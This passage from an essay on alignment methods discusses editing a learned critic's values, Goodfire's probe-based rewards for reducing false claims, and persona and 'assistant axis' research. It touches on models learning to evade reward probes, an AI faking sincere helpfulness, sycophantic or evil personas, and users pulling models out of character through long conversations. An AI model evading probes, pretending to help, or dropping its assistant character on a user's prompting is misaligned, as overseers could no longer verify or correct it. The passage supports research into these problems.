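Byrnes's plan doesn't require a single outermost goal. It applies to a future AI that learns somewhat the way he thinks the brain does. In such an AI, the critic assigns each thought a value, and these values control which plans the AI acts on.

He compares the plan to a teenager hearing the person they most admire say that the moon is wonderful. Anything involving the moon becomes more attractive to the teenager, though they don't acquire a precise goal. In his simplified account, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose the thought of a moon poster is half about the moon and half about posters. If the value of "moon" rises from 0 to 10 and the value of "posters" stays at 0, the value of the thought rises from 0 to 5. Developers would similarly raise the value that the critic gives to "human flourishing", by editing it directly.

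A simple average handles the thought of blowing up the moon badly, because that thought also contains the moon. Byrnes thinks the value in such cases depends on the change over time, so a thought in which the moon is present and then absent would get a negative value. He is somewhat unsure about the details.

Existing values are another difficulty. If developers set the value of everything except human flourishing to zero, a perfect planner would still recharge its batteries, because it would infer that it can't help anyone with a flat battery. A real agent probably can't derive every useful step from its final goal, so it needs to value useful habits directly. Byrnes suggests letting these habits regain value by contributing to human flourishing. But the critic doesn't fundamentally distinguish final goals from useful steps, so the AI might later decide that it cares about some of the steps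 for their own sake.

A comment on Wentworth's 2022 post, which proposes the same approach, raises a further problem with concepts such as corrigibility. Developers can find the concept of "human flourishing" by showing the AI examples of it and recording what becomes active. To find "I am being helpful", they would need to record the AI while it was sincerely trying to help, but it might behave the same way when only pretending. The plan may therefore work best for the most ambitious targets, whose meaning is hardest to verify.

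This approach handles scattered values better than Wentworth's because it adds a strong new preference without having to find and remove every old one, but nobody can predict how the AI will weigh the new preference against the old ones. The approach also needs a critic that guides the AI's decisions while it runs. Developers often use a critic to train language models, but they don't normally keep it in deployment.

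### Rewards computed from internal features

Developers can also leave the model's goals where they are and use an internal concept to shape them through training. The interpretability company Goodfire reports an experiment of this kind. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. The method works as follows:

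1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answers, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. Further probes estimate whether the response dealt with the mistake, and training rewards the model accordingly.

All the probes learned from the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web for some of its checks. Using the probes instead of Gemini during training was about 90 times cheaper.

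The company's main result is that false claims fell by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model writing differently without assistance. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing an answer, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The full figure also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections and using the probes to choose one. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model made roughly 30% fewer false claims without any training.

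The number of factual claims per answer hardly changed, so the model had not simply become vaguer. But most of the improvement depended on components outside the model and would disappear without them. The 10 points are the relevant evidence about replacing a goal. Gemini also judged the final answers, so any consistent mistakes it made would have affected both the training and the score.

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the trained model's text, to keep the trained model from learning to evade the probes. The trained model could then raise its reward only by writing different text. The researchers accept that with more optimization it might still find text that the probes score too highly. In their experiment, the probes ranked corrections equally well when run on the trained model's own activations.

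Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes the more ambitious aim of controlling what a model learns from each example. In its illustration, a model trained on mathematics written in the style of a pirate learns both the mathematics and the style. Deleting the pirate direction from each update doesn't work, because the model learns to represent the style another way. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this problem, and suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. It also says its current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

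A reward of this kind has the same weakness as a goal that developers select by inspection. The probe represents what Gemini accepted as a good correction, which could differ from a true one. People can check whether a factual correction is true, but for a target such as corrigibility they would have to train the probe on judgements that nobody can yet verify in the difficult cases.

### Selecting a character

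The search for a goal slot looks misguided if a language model's goals are those of a character it plays. A model that predicts human writing learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant, may mostly select one of these characters and make it the default. The participant who argued that people can plan for goals they don't hold similarly suggested, under the 2025 update, that current alignment methods work somewhat like a role-play that never stops.

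The finding that a model's preferences reversed when it adopted an evil persona fits this view. So does *Persona Vectors* (2025), in which Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activations that represent evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they took the difference between the model's average activations when prompted to show it and when prompted to avoid it. Adding a direction made the model show the trait, and shifts along these directions during further training correlated with changes in its personality. Adding the direction for a bad trait during training could prevent the model from acquiring that trait, apparently because its weights no longer had to change to fit the data.

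Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 roles and compared the resulting activations. The main direction of variation corresponded to how closely a role resembled the models' default assistant. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. A similar direction existed before post-training, when it was associated with helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches. This supports the idea that post-training builds on a character the model could already represent.

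If this view is right, developers can replace something much larger than a subgoal with existing tools. But a developer who selects the character "helpful consultant" also gets whatever else the model associates with consultants, and can't assume that the character's idea of helping is the intended one. Developers can also choose only characters that the model can construct from human writing, which contains few examples of someone who is much more capable than humans and willingly accepts their correction.

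Selecting a character also doesn't make it permanent. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from the assistant character during emotional conversations and discussions about their own nature. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis roughly halved harmful responses to prompts designed to draw the model out of character. If developers can replace a character with a small edit, a user may also be able to replace it through a long enough conversation.
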